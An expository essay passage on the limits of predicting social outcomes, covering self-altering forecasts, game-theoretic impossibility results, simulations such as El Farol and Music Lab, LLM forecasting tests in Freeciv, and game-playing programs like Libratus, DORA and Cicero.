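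The combined result of many people's choices can be predictable even if each choice isn't. Suppose each of a million people votes for a party with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. Nobody could predict a single vote better than chance, but the party's share of the vote would have a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points. This depends on the votes being independent, because a scandal that pushes everyone the same way doesn't average out. Averaging also helps little with predicting outcomes that depend on a handful of people, such as whether two governments keep a truce.

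### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a social forecast can change the behavior it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that this ruins economic forecasting, because any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that made it wrong.

Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover, and can get off early at Canterbury. He should get off there if Moriarty expects him to go to Dover, but stay on the train if Moriarty expects him to get off at Canterbury. However many steps ahead one of them thinks, the other could think one step further, so neither can reach a definite prediction that would still be right if the other knew about it.

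Some forecasts defeat themselves, but others reinforce themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, which makes the prediction less accurate. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, at least one forecast must be self-consistent.

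Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast were a tie, but supporters become complacent as the forecast rises, so that the vote share is 0.6 − 0.4(p − 0.5), where p is the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 56%, and if the pollster publishes 56% instead, the candidate gets 57.6%. The forecast matches the result only when p = 0.8 − 0.4p, which gives a forecast of about 57.1%.

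The proof shows that this forecast exists, but to calculate it, the pollster has to know how voters will react. Predicting that reaction is another forecasting problem, and possibly a harder one. In the example, the pollster would need to know both the 0.6 and the 0.4. Even a rough estimate of the reaction helps. A pollster who assumes the reaction is half its actual strength would publish 58.3% and get a result of 56.7%, an error of 1.7 points instead of 4.

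More than one forecast can also be self-consistent, meaning that it comes true if people believe it. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, and if they believe a forecast that it is safe, it survives. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how depositors will react has to choose between these forecasts, and that choice partly determines the outcome.

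Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) relays the objection that people's reactions are rarely continuous, so the proof almost never applies. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success is below a fixed threshold. Near that threshold, a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to the student.

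Perdomo proved that a forecaster can become calibrated even if a slight change in the forecast makes the chance of an event jump, and without knowing in advance how the event will respond to forecasts. The forecaster makes forecasts for many similar cases, learns from the outcomes, and chooses at random among the forecasting rules used along the way. But calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In one of Perdomo's examples, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below if it is higher, so no single forecast can match the chance it produces. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, but gets a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as a forecaster who knows nothing. Publishing 0% would give a score of 0.01, because it would lower the chance of the event to 1%. A forecaster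 with that much influence can get a good score by steering events without understanding them any better.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of policy models in 1976. Past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers come to expect higher prices and demand higher wages, and the relationship no longer holds. Perdomo considers this the same problem. The Lucas critique is a reason to forecast from first principles, because people's aims may stay the same when a new policy changes their behaviour, but this only helps if the forecaster has the aims right.

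Keeping a forecast private avoids the problem, as long as nobody acts on it. But strategists usually want forecasts so they can act on them, and their opponents can watch what they do.

### Reasoners who predict each other

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked whether perfectly rational players can learn to predict each other by playing. Their example is matching pennies, which resembles the chase to Dover. Two players each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match, while B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, in equilibrium both players choose at random, showing heads half the time. Foster and Young count a prediction as good if it gets these probabilities right, which each player can do even though neither can predict the other's next coin.

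They then change the prizes so that two heads win an ice cream cone, two tails a milkshake, and so on, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. For players who care only about the current round, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose A makes a prediction about B and plays the one best reply to it. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this reply and plays the move that beats it, so A's prediction was wrong.
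2. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.
3. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both moves have exactly the same expected value.
4. B's prediction depends on the moves so far, so there are only finitely many predictions B could be making in a given round. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that they make the two moves exactly equal is zero.

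At least one player therefore predicts badly in every round. Foster and Young extended this result to players who plan ahead. They proved that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. According to the abstract, predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

The theorem assumes two players with almost exactly opposed interests, in a game where every equilibrium has both of them randomising over all their moves. Each player's payoffs differ from commonly known values by small random amounts that only that player knows. The players optimise perfectly and learn only from each other's moves. For a much wider class of games, Foster and Young prove only that the probability of at least one player failing to learn is above zero.

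Real conflicts often break these assumptions. Governments have spies, who learn things that the other side's moves don't reveal. In many situations people want to be predictable, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road. The theorem also concerns only the players' own predictions. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may find regularities in average behaviour, such as the share of heads approaching its equilibrium value, while the players keep failing to predict each other.

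A player cannot predict an opponent by simulating them if the opponent is doing the same, because, as *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains, each simulation has to contain the other. Bayesian players can learn to predict each other if each initially gives the other's actual strategy a nonzero probability. That is hard to arrange, because each player's best strategy depends on their beliefs about the other and may fall outside the strategies the other considered possible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this problem as a self-referential loop.

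Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found a way out of the loop in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They constructed a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer program could follow, and also the best strategies of players who reason about that same set. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, whose theorem allows exceptions with probability zero, such as payoffs that a program can compute. The solution is far from practical because it is only "limit-computable", which means that a computer can get closer and closer to the right answer but may never be able to tell how close it is.

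Most people don't reason like this, and often just repeat what has worked. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) simulated two players who learn this way, in games with random payoffs and 50 moves for each player. Each player keeps a score Q for every move. At each step, the player shrinks the old score by a fraction α, adds what the move would earn against the opponent's current mix of moves, and then plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). A small α gives the players a long memory, and a large β makes them strongly prefer the moves with the highest scores.

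When one player's gains were close to the other's losses and memories were short, the players usually settled on fixed probabilities. With long memories and less opposed payoffs, the probabilities often kept changing, either in cycles or chaotically. The learning rule contains no randomness, so these changes came entirely from the players adapting to each other.

An observer could still predict the simpler patterns by finding an earlier moment when play looked similar and checking what happened next. This stops working when the chaos involves many independent dimensions, because play almost never returns close enough to an earlier state. Galla and Farmer conjecture that no learning method could cope with some games, although the abstract published in 2013 limits the main finding to "at least for some learning algorithms". Even in such chaotic play, payoffs had calm periods interrupted by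 bursts of large changes, as prices do in financial markets, so an observer might be able to predict when large swings were likely but not their direction.

Later simulations suggest that the finding applies to more than one learning rule. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found that six well-known rules typically fail to settle in complicated, competitive games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reports that complex dynamics become more likely as the number of players increases. It is less clear how well these results describe people. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with estimates from laboratory experiments and concluded that real players may be near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used small games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics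 in 2 x 2 games* (2017) leaves open whether such chaos would appear in experiments.

In games where the players' interests are nearly opposed, Foster and Young's perfect reasoners fail, but Galla and Farmer's simple learners can settle down. The simple learners sometimes play a move that looks slightly worse, so they can keep to fixed probabilities without needing the moves to look exactly equally good, as a perfect optimiser does. Better reasoning by the people involved can therefore make their behaviour harder to predict. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* reports a similar result from a simulation of agents competing for a resource. A few agents with foresight did better than a crowd without it, but when many agents had foresight, those with more of it got less of the resource, and the system rarely settled.

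### Correcting instead of predicting

Someone who can keep intervening needs less foresight than someone who has to make a forecast and wait. On Heninger's table, a ball placed to within 0.1 mm becomes unpredictable after about three bounces. But if a player could nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow to only about 0.5 mm before the next nudge, and the ball could stay in play indefinitely. The player would need to predict only one bounce ahead. Real experts use an easier method. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it, so it seldom enters the chaotic part of the board.

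Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that people deal with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good planner can avoid plans that depend on unpredictable details. One reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer, since a small push can have a large effect. Another agreed, but said this holds only while the steering continues.

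Forecasters can also correct their forecasts repeatedly instead of learning in advance how people will react. If the election could be rerun, the pollster could publish 60%, see 56%, publish that, see 57.6%, and after a few more rounds reach 57.1% without learning the formula. This works because voters react fairly weakly to the forecast. If the 0.4 in the formula were 1.4, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Elections aren't rerun, but a traffic service can adjust its forecasts this way every day.

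Opponents can make corrections too. One LessWrong reader pointed out that people can undo a much more intelligent actor's interference if they observe and respond faster. Speed and access to information may then matter more than the quality of the original plan.

How much foresight an actor needs depends on how often it can act and how much harm its mistakes do. Mediators who renew a truce every two weeks can respond to each violation, so they don't need to know whether it will hold six months later. A government considering a surprise attack has to get most of its predictions right beforehand, because it can't undo the attack.

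## Evidence from simplified social models

Researchers can restart a simulated or experimental world from the same point many times and count the results. If a simulated truce lasts in 620 of 1,000 reruns, the best possible forecast was about 62%, and researchers can measure a forecaster's error separately from the irreducible uncertainty. A real truce happens only once, so if it collapses, nobody can tell whether a 70% chance of lasting was a good forecast.

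American intelligence agencies have used this idea to study how well people judge what would have happened if someone had acted differently. IARPA's *Intelligence Value* describes a programme called FOCUS, which had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations because real history cannot be rerun.

### The El Farol bar

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up. The people can't consult each other and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 to turn up, and otherwise stays at home.

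No one can logically deduce a forecast that would stay correct if everyone used it. If all 100 people predict that the bar will be quiet, they all go and it is packed, and if they all predict that it will be packed, it is empty. To predict the others' forecasts, a person has to know which method each of them uses, and a great many methods fit the attendance figures.

So Arthur gave the simulated people simple rules. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. These are four of the rules:

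| Rule | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | Go |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | Go |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 65 | Stay at home |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | Stay at home |

Each person received a few rules at random from a pool of several dozen, tracked how accurate each rule had been, and followed the most accurate one.

Average attendance always converged to 60. Individuals kept switching rules, but on average 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer. Arthur explains that departures from this split correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, which would discredit those rules and favour the ones that predicted about 30. Regular cycles disappeared for a similar reason. People who expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier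 stayed at home, which prevented the crowd.

The 40/60 split is also an equilibrium of the game, though none of the simulated people worked it out. If each of 100 people independently had a 60% chance of going, attendance would have a standard deviation of about 5. An outsider who forecast 60 every week would usually be close, and even a much better reasoner could not improve on that forecast without other information.

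Arthur's own bar model, by contrast, has no randomness once the people have their rules, so the irreducible uncertainty depends entirely on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who knew everybody's rules and the past attendance could calculate next week's attendance exactly, while the people in the model, who see only the past attendance, keep getting it wrong.

Arthur expected that more intelligent rules would make no qualitative difference, but did not test this. Variety in the rules does matter, because if all 100 people had the same set, they would all make the same choice, and attendance could only be 0 or 100.

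### Eight histories of the same songs

In many markets people copy each other, unlike the people in Arthur's bar, who avoid each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied this copying in an experiment often called Music Lab. It had 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

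Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Each world started with zero downloads, so the eight worlds were eight separate histories of the same market. Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants who saw download counts were shown the songs in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

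They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A song with 2% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 8% in a third would have differences of 2, 4 and 6 points, so its unpredictability would be 4 points.

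In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in all eight influenced worlds than in the world where people chose independently, and it was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which made the download counts more prominent but also moved popular songs to the top, where people may have been more likely to try them regardless of the counts.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most between worlds, so the hits, which a record company would most want to predict, were the hardest to predict.

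Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, however much skill or information one has. That is slightly too strong, because someone who knew each participant's taste and the order in which they would arrive could presumably have predicted some of the differences between the worlds. But no record company knows anything like that, and the limit is real for a forecaster who knows only the songs and the general audience. Prediction may be even harder outside the experiment, where the researchers suspect that advertising, critics and friends make social influence much stronger.

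The limit also applies only to forecasts made before the first download. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews a study of Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter in which the speed of early spread almost entirely determined how predictable an item's popularity was. Without that signal, predictions quickly got worse. A forecaster who can wait a day to see how an item spreads may therefore do better than a much cleverer forecaster who has to predict immediately.

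### Retweets and a simulated ceiling

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried the harder task, predicting success in advance, with far more data than most social forecasters have. They used 852 million tweets containing links, from February 2015, and tried to predict how many retweets each would get. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

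They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. An R² of 0 means a model does no better than always predicting the average outcome, and 1 means perfect prediction, as with a Brier skill score that uses the average as its baseline.

Models that used only information about the content, such as its topic and how often people had retweeted the same link before, had an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to almost 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets for the user's last 200 tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets with complete data. That average alone predicted retweets almost as well as all the information combined, so the heuristic "this tweet will do about as well as this person's tweets usually do" nearly matched the best model.

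Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variation is chance. The result is suggestive, but the models had only crude labels for the content, such as the website and topic. They had no information about whether a joke was funny, which a person or a current language model could try to judge. Martin and colleagues also point out that an earlier model was very well calibrated but explained only about a third of the variation. They infer that some of its errors came from chance. But a forecaster who knows little can still be well calibrated, like the one who gives every ceasefire the same 38%.

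To separate chance from ignorance, they simulated a network of 7 million users in which links spread like a disease. Each link has a contagiousness R₀, the average number of people each sharer passes it to. They ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 values of R₀, 8 billion in all. Cascades with the same starting user and the same R₀ differ only by chance, so the variation among them limits the R² that a forecaster who knows both exactly can achieve.

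| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
| Real Twitter, earlier model | 0.34 |
| Real Twitter, best model in the 2016 study | 0.48 |
| Simulation, all links equally contagious | at most 0.93 |
| Simulation, contagiousness averages 0.2 and varies by 15% | at most 0.60 |

Variety lowers the ceiling even though the forecaster knows how contagious each link is. The likely reason, according to Martin and colleagues, is that more contagious links have larger cascades whose size also varies more. In a textbook version of the process, the number of people each sharer infects follows a Poisson distribution and nobody's contacts overlap. The average cascade size is then 1/(1 − R₀) and the variance is R₀/(1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average size by only 14% but more than doubles the variance, so the forecaster can explain only a little of the added variation.

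Imperfect knowledge lowers the limit on predictive accuracy further. With R₀ at 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of R₀ grew from 20% to 30%. Estimating how contagious a video is to within 30% would probably satisfy a marketing department, but it would still leave more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

### Replaying a strategy game

Freeciv is a free clone of the strategy game Civilization, in which rival civilisations found cities, make treaties and conquer each other. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use it to test large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the game is useful because researchers can load an old save, change only one thing and play on, which lets them measure the effect of that change directly.

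Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a pilot from June. They paused games at turn 60 and gave the models a written report on the state of the world. They then copied the saved game and either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. The results are hard to interpret. The average "intervention gain" was positive for all nine models, between 0.013 and 0.062. But in a check on one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the model was told about the switch to a republic, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations. They continued each game only once, so a difference between two versions could be partly luck.

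In *ForecastBench-Sim*, a larger study from November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) solved the problem of luck by replaying each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60, but they didn't change anything in the saved games. They asked 24 models questions such as whether one civilisation would capture a city from another, and compared the answers with how often it happened in the replays. Neither study both alters a Freeciv game and replays it many times, so average causal effects in Freeciv still haven't been measured well.

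On 750 questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, no model beat the base rate, which here means how often the same thing happened in the other games. Lee and colleagues report each forecaster's error above the floor. They chose questions spread about evenly over the range of probabilities, which puts the floor itself at roughly 0.18 and gives these approximate Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Error above the floor | Brier score |
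|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the true probabilities | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always 50% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Base rate from other games | 0.074 | 0.26 |
| Best model | 0.103 | 0.29 |
| Average model | 0.141 | 0.32 |

The base rate beat the models, but it had an unfair advantage because it came from thousands of replays of similar games, which the models never saw. The models also had to answer at their lowest available reasoning setting, so this was a poor test of careful reasoning. The floor of 0.18 assumes knowledge of everything in the saved game, while the report didn't include a map. Nobody knows how close to the floor a perfect reasoner could get with the report alone.

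In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the models one true fact about turns 61 to 90, for instance that a civilisation had lost three cities. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was wrong so often that, on average, the forecasts didn't improve.

The models did better in other simulated worlds. In a version of SimCity with no mayor, 17 of the 24 beat the base rate. This may be because the city has no rivals who start wars, but the questions and reports also differed. In a simulated epidemic, 19 models beat a baseline taken from other epidemics, but only 7 beat a forecast made from the report alone with the standard equations for the spread of disease. Reasoning from first principles beat both the heuristic and most of the models here, but the simulated disease spread roughly as the equations assume,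 an advantage that social forecasters rarely have.

It is not yet clear whether more capable models forecast Freeciv better. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) found that more capable models gave better numerical forecasts 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. They extrapolated growth too far, so they did badly when a war or collapse ended it. In the November study, more capable models forecast better at every horizon, but the longest was 150 turns, and the games and questions were different. The June pilot had only ten human participants, who did about as well as if they had given every possible answer the same probability.

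### Societies of simulated people

Researchers have also begun to use LLMs instead of simple rules to simulate people in social models. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the agents can move around and talk to each other. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), the 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

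If such agents behaved enough like people, a forecaster could simulate an election or a negotiation a thousand times before it happened. *FlockVote* (2025) simulated American voters and reproduced the state-by-state result of the 2024 presidential election except in Nevada, where the simulated margin was only 0.17%. But the paper appeared a year after the vote, so this is a reconstruction, not a forecast. Assuming that every state would vote as it did in 2020 gets 44 of the 50 right, five fewer than the simulation. *PoliticalSim* (2026) covered seven countries, and in four of them its ranking of parties by seats had a correlation above 0.6 with the real ranking. That is a modest result, since the largest parties often stay the largest.

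The agents can also reproduce a human group's overall behaviour without matching how individual people behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared them with people in a cooperation experiment. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as in the human groups. But the agents differed from each other less than people do, and they followed different rules in responding to others' cooperation. If the experiment were changed, those rules might well produce a different pattern from the human one.

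The lack of variety seems to be common. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) mentions an evacuation simulation in which agents with different personalities moved in surprisingly similar ways, and warns against trusting exact proportions from such models even when the general pattern looks right. This is a serious flaw in a tool for measuring predictability, because attendance at Arthur's bar stays near 60 only when people use different rules, and the limit on predicting cascades depends on how much the links differ. A simulated society of nearly identical agents could be much more or much less stable than the real one.

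Simulated organisations have similar problems. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) had agents play companies responding to a 2024 American programme to share AI research resources. The simulated Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, while the real companies made separate commitments to the government. That study compared its simulation with real events, but 15 of the 35 studies in a review it cites relied only on subjective judgments of whether the agents' behaviour was realistic. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) is one reaction to this literature.

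### From a model's ceiling to a real one

Music Lab is the strongest evidence that a ceiling on predictability can exist, because its participants were real people and its eight worlds differed only by chance. But it doesn't measure how predictable next year's hit songs are, let alone the next war. Their predictability depends on how strongly people influence each other and what the forecaster can find out.

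Even for Twitter, the room for better prediction depends on how much contagiousness varies between links, which nobody has measured. If links are all about equally contagious, the ceiling on accuracy is near 0.93, and the best model captured only about half of what was possible. If contagiousness varies by 15%, the ceiling is 0.60, which leaves little room for improvement. Martin and colleagues favour a ceiling close to what they achieved, and suspect that it is lower still in areas with less data. This may be right for other things that spread by copying, but it is less convincing for a vote share, where many independent choices can average out.

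A forecaster's habits may carry over from simulated worlds to reality better than the ceilings do. In Freeciv, the models estimated levels that outcomes 150 turns ahead would have a 25% chance of exceeding, but the outcomes exceeded those levels 56% of the time. With historical American measles data, this happened 82% of the time at 20 weeks. The models' rankings across the simulated worlds also agreed closely with two leaderboards for real-world forecasting, though only weakly with a third. But more capable models tend to do well on all of these tests, and after adjusting for general ability, Lee and colleagues could not rule out that the remaining agreement was due to chance.

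## Evidence from games against human players

In a game, everyone knows the rules and what counts as winning, so a player can predict outcomes from first principles without having to discover the causes. This makes games a favorable test of that method, but how well it works depends greatly on how many players there are and whether they need each other's cooperation.

### Two thirds of the average

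In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to each write down a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the person closest to two thirds of the average won 20 marks, or about $13.

Players can seemingly work out what to write from the rules alone. The average can't exceed 100, so no number above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees that, the average can't exceed 67, so no number above 44 makes sense. Repeating this step eventually rules out every number except 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

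None of the 67 people who played this version chose the equilibrium, 0, in the first round. Their average was 36.7, so the best choice was about 24.5, two-thirds of the average. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who said 30 without much thought.

Nagel's explanation is that people start from 50 and take only a few steps of reasoning. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the others and picks either a random number or the obvious middle one. A level-k player picks the best reply to players of level k − 1, which in this game is about 50 × (2/3)^k.

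| Level | Guess | What the player assumes about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Nothing |
| 1 | 33 | They average 50 |
| 2 | 22 | They are level 1 |
| 3 | 15 | They are level 2 |
| No limit | 0 | They also reason without limit |

Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. A level-2 player would have done well, though partly by luck, because real groups mix several levels. If a third of the group is at each of levels 0, 1 and 2, the average guess is 35 and the winning number is 23. The ideal player estimates the mixture and picks the number that would win against it, which is still reasoning from an explicit model of the other players. The equilibrium player loses because their model wrongly assumes that everyone else reasons perfectly.

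Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The averages kept falling, but Nagel found no sign that people learned to reason in more steps. They mostly took about two steps down from the last average, so multiplying that average by 4/9 gives a simple forecast of the next winning number. In the second round, that forecast would have missed by 1.1 to 3.3 points in the four groups, while a forecast of 0 would have missed by 13 to 19.

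The equilibrium is a poor guess even against better-informed opponents. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which professionals at conferences played in groups of 18. Many of them presumably knew the theory, but their average guess was 19, which made the winning number about 13.

### When the equilibrium can't lose

With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one player says 0 and the other says 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is closer to 0. So a player who chooses 0 can't lose, yet Alekseenko and colleagues report that only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of a conference audience chose it. Here a player who calculates from the rules beats one who relies on habit, without having to predict the opponent's choice.

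The same is true more generally of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an equilibrium strategy earns an average of v against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. By definition, that opponent has no better reply, so any other reply leaves the first player with at least v. If the game treats both players equally, or they take turns in each seat, v is zero and an equilibrium player can't lose on average. This guarantee doesn't depend on predicting the opponent, so an equilibrium player also avoids the problem that Foster and Young's perfect reasoners have.

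This safety can mean smaller winnings. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. A player who noticed that habit and always played paper would average 25 more wins than losses in every 100 rounds, until the opponent noticed the repeated paper.

Players can make many more kinds of mistakes in poker, and human habits often lose money against a near-equilibrium strategy that doesn't try to exploit them. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It had learned from the rules by playing against itself, without studying human hands. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the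 two forced bets). Between sessions, the program worked out better responses to bet sizes the professionals had used. It did this to fix weaknesses in its own strategy, not to predict how they would play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, got a similar result in a far larger game. In Diplomacy, players fight for control of a map of Europe by writing orders that all take effect at the same time, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders. The program, called DORA, first trained on a two-player version, France against Austria. On each turn of its training games it did the following:

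1. A neural network proposed promising sets of orders for each side.
2. The program tried small changes to those orders and added any that did better.
3. It calculated an approximate equilibrium among these candidates, assuming the network's estimates of the resulting positions were right.
4. It usually played that equilibrium, and used the results to improve the network's proposals and estimates.

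DORA then played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it beforehand. Its average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of luck.

However, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose only if the equilibrium is exact. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat DORA, it won 90.5% of its games. DORA's strategy had large weaknesses that top human players hadn't found. A program can therefore play much better than the best humans and still lose badly to an opponent that studies it for long enough.

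### Seven players who need each other

The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, and none can get far alone. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. "No press" means the players can't send each other messages, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on this version, again without human games, and then played one copy of a program against six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would average a score of about 14.3%.

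| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA's method, started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and then searched for an equilibrium among human-like moves. A single DORA did slightly worse than average against six copies of SearchBot, although six DORAs beat a single SearchBot by a wide margin.

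The likely reason is that Diplomacy has many equilibria. Two allies attacking a third player have to agree on which of them attacks and which supports, and an order to support does nothing unless it exactly matches the attack. Either arrangement works if both allies expect it, but the rules don't specify which one other players will expect. DORA had learned different customs from the ones people use.

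DORA also did badly among copies of itself from a separate training run, so human irrationality doesn't explain this result. More calculation by the same method wouldn't obviously have helped, because DORA lacked information about how its opponents played. The version that started from human games had that information, and it did best when it kept choosing from human-like moves throughout its training games.

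DORA's weakness also depended on its opponents. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games. That is well above an equal share of about 14%, but SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. These opponents were all programs, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about people.

Later programs kept their planning close to human play by means of a formula. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to

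(probability that a human would choose it) × e^(value of the move / λ).

The higher the number λ, the more closely the program follows human habits. Suppose people choose a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20%, and the bold move is worth 0.1 more. The program plays the bold move 22% of the time with λ at 1, 40% with λ at 0.1, and 97% with λ at 0.02. A program can use the formula both to choose its own moves and to predict those of other players. The prediction assumes that people have habits but tend to depart from them when the stakes are high enough.

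Jacob, Wu and colleagues tested a similar combination of imitation and planning in chess and Go in 2022. It played better than a program that only imitated people, and also predicted human moves more accurately. Good human players plan ahead, so a model that includes some planning can predict their moves better than one based only on what people usually do.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) tested this approach in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Two versions of the program had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

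Meta's Cicero, described in *Science* in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including private negotiation in English. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, chose a reply that did well against those predictions while still favouring moves a human might make, and wrote messages to match its plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have favoured a program that can write messages faster than people. Not all the opponents were experts, so the result suggests that Cicero was as good as strong human players, but not clearly better than the best.

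### Cooking with a stranger

In the video game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and score points together by making and serving soup. Neither gains from deceiving the other, so the game is a fairly pure test of how well a player predicts a partner.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) compared programs trained by self-play with programs trained to cooperate with a simple model that imitated human players. The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves, but significantly worse than the other programs when paired with the human model. The difference was in the same direction but smaller when the partners were real people. The programs trained with a human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

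Carroll and colleagues also tried a program that planned its moves by calculation. Taking human behaviour into account helped this planner only when it had the exact model that controlled its partner's moves. An approximate model of people may therefore help such a planner less than one might hope, at least if the planner treats the model as exact.

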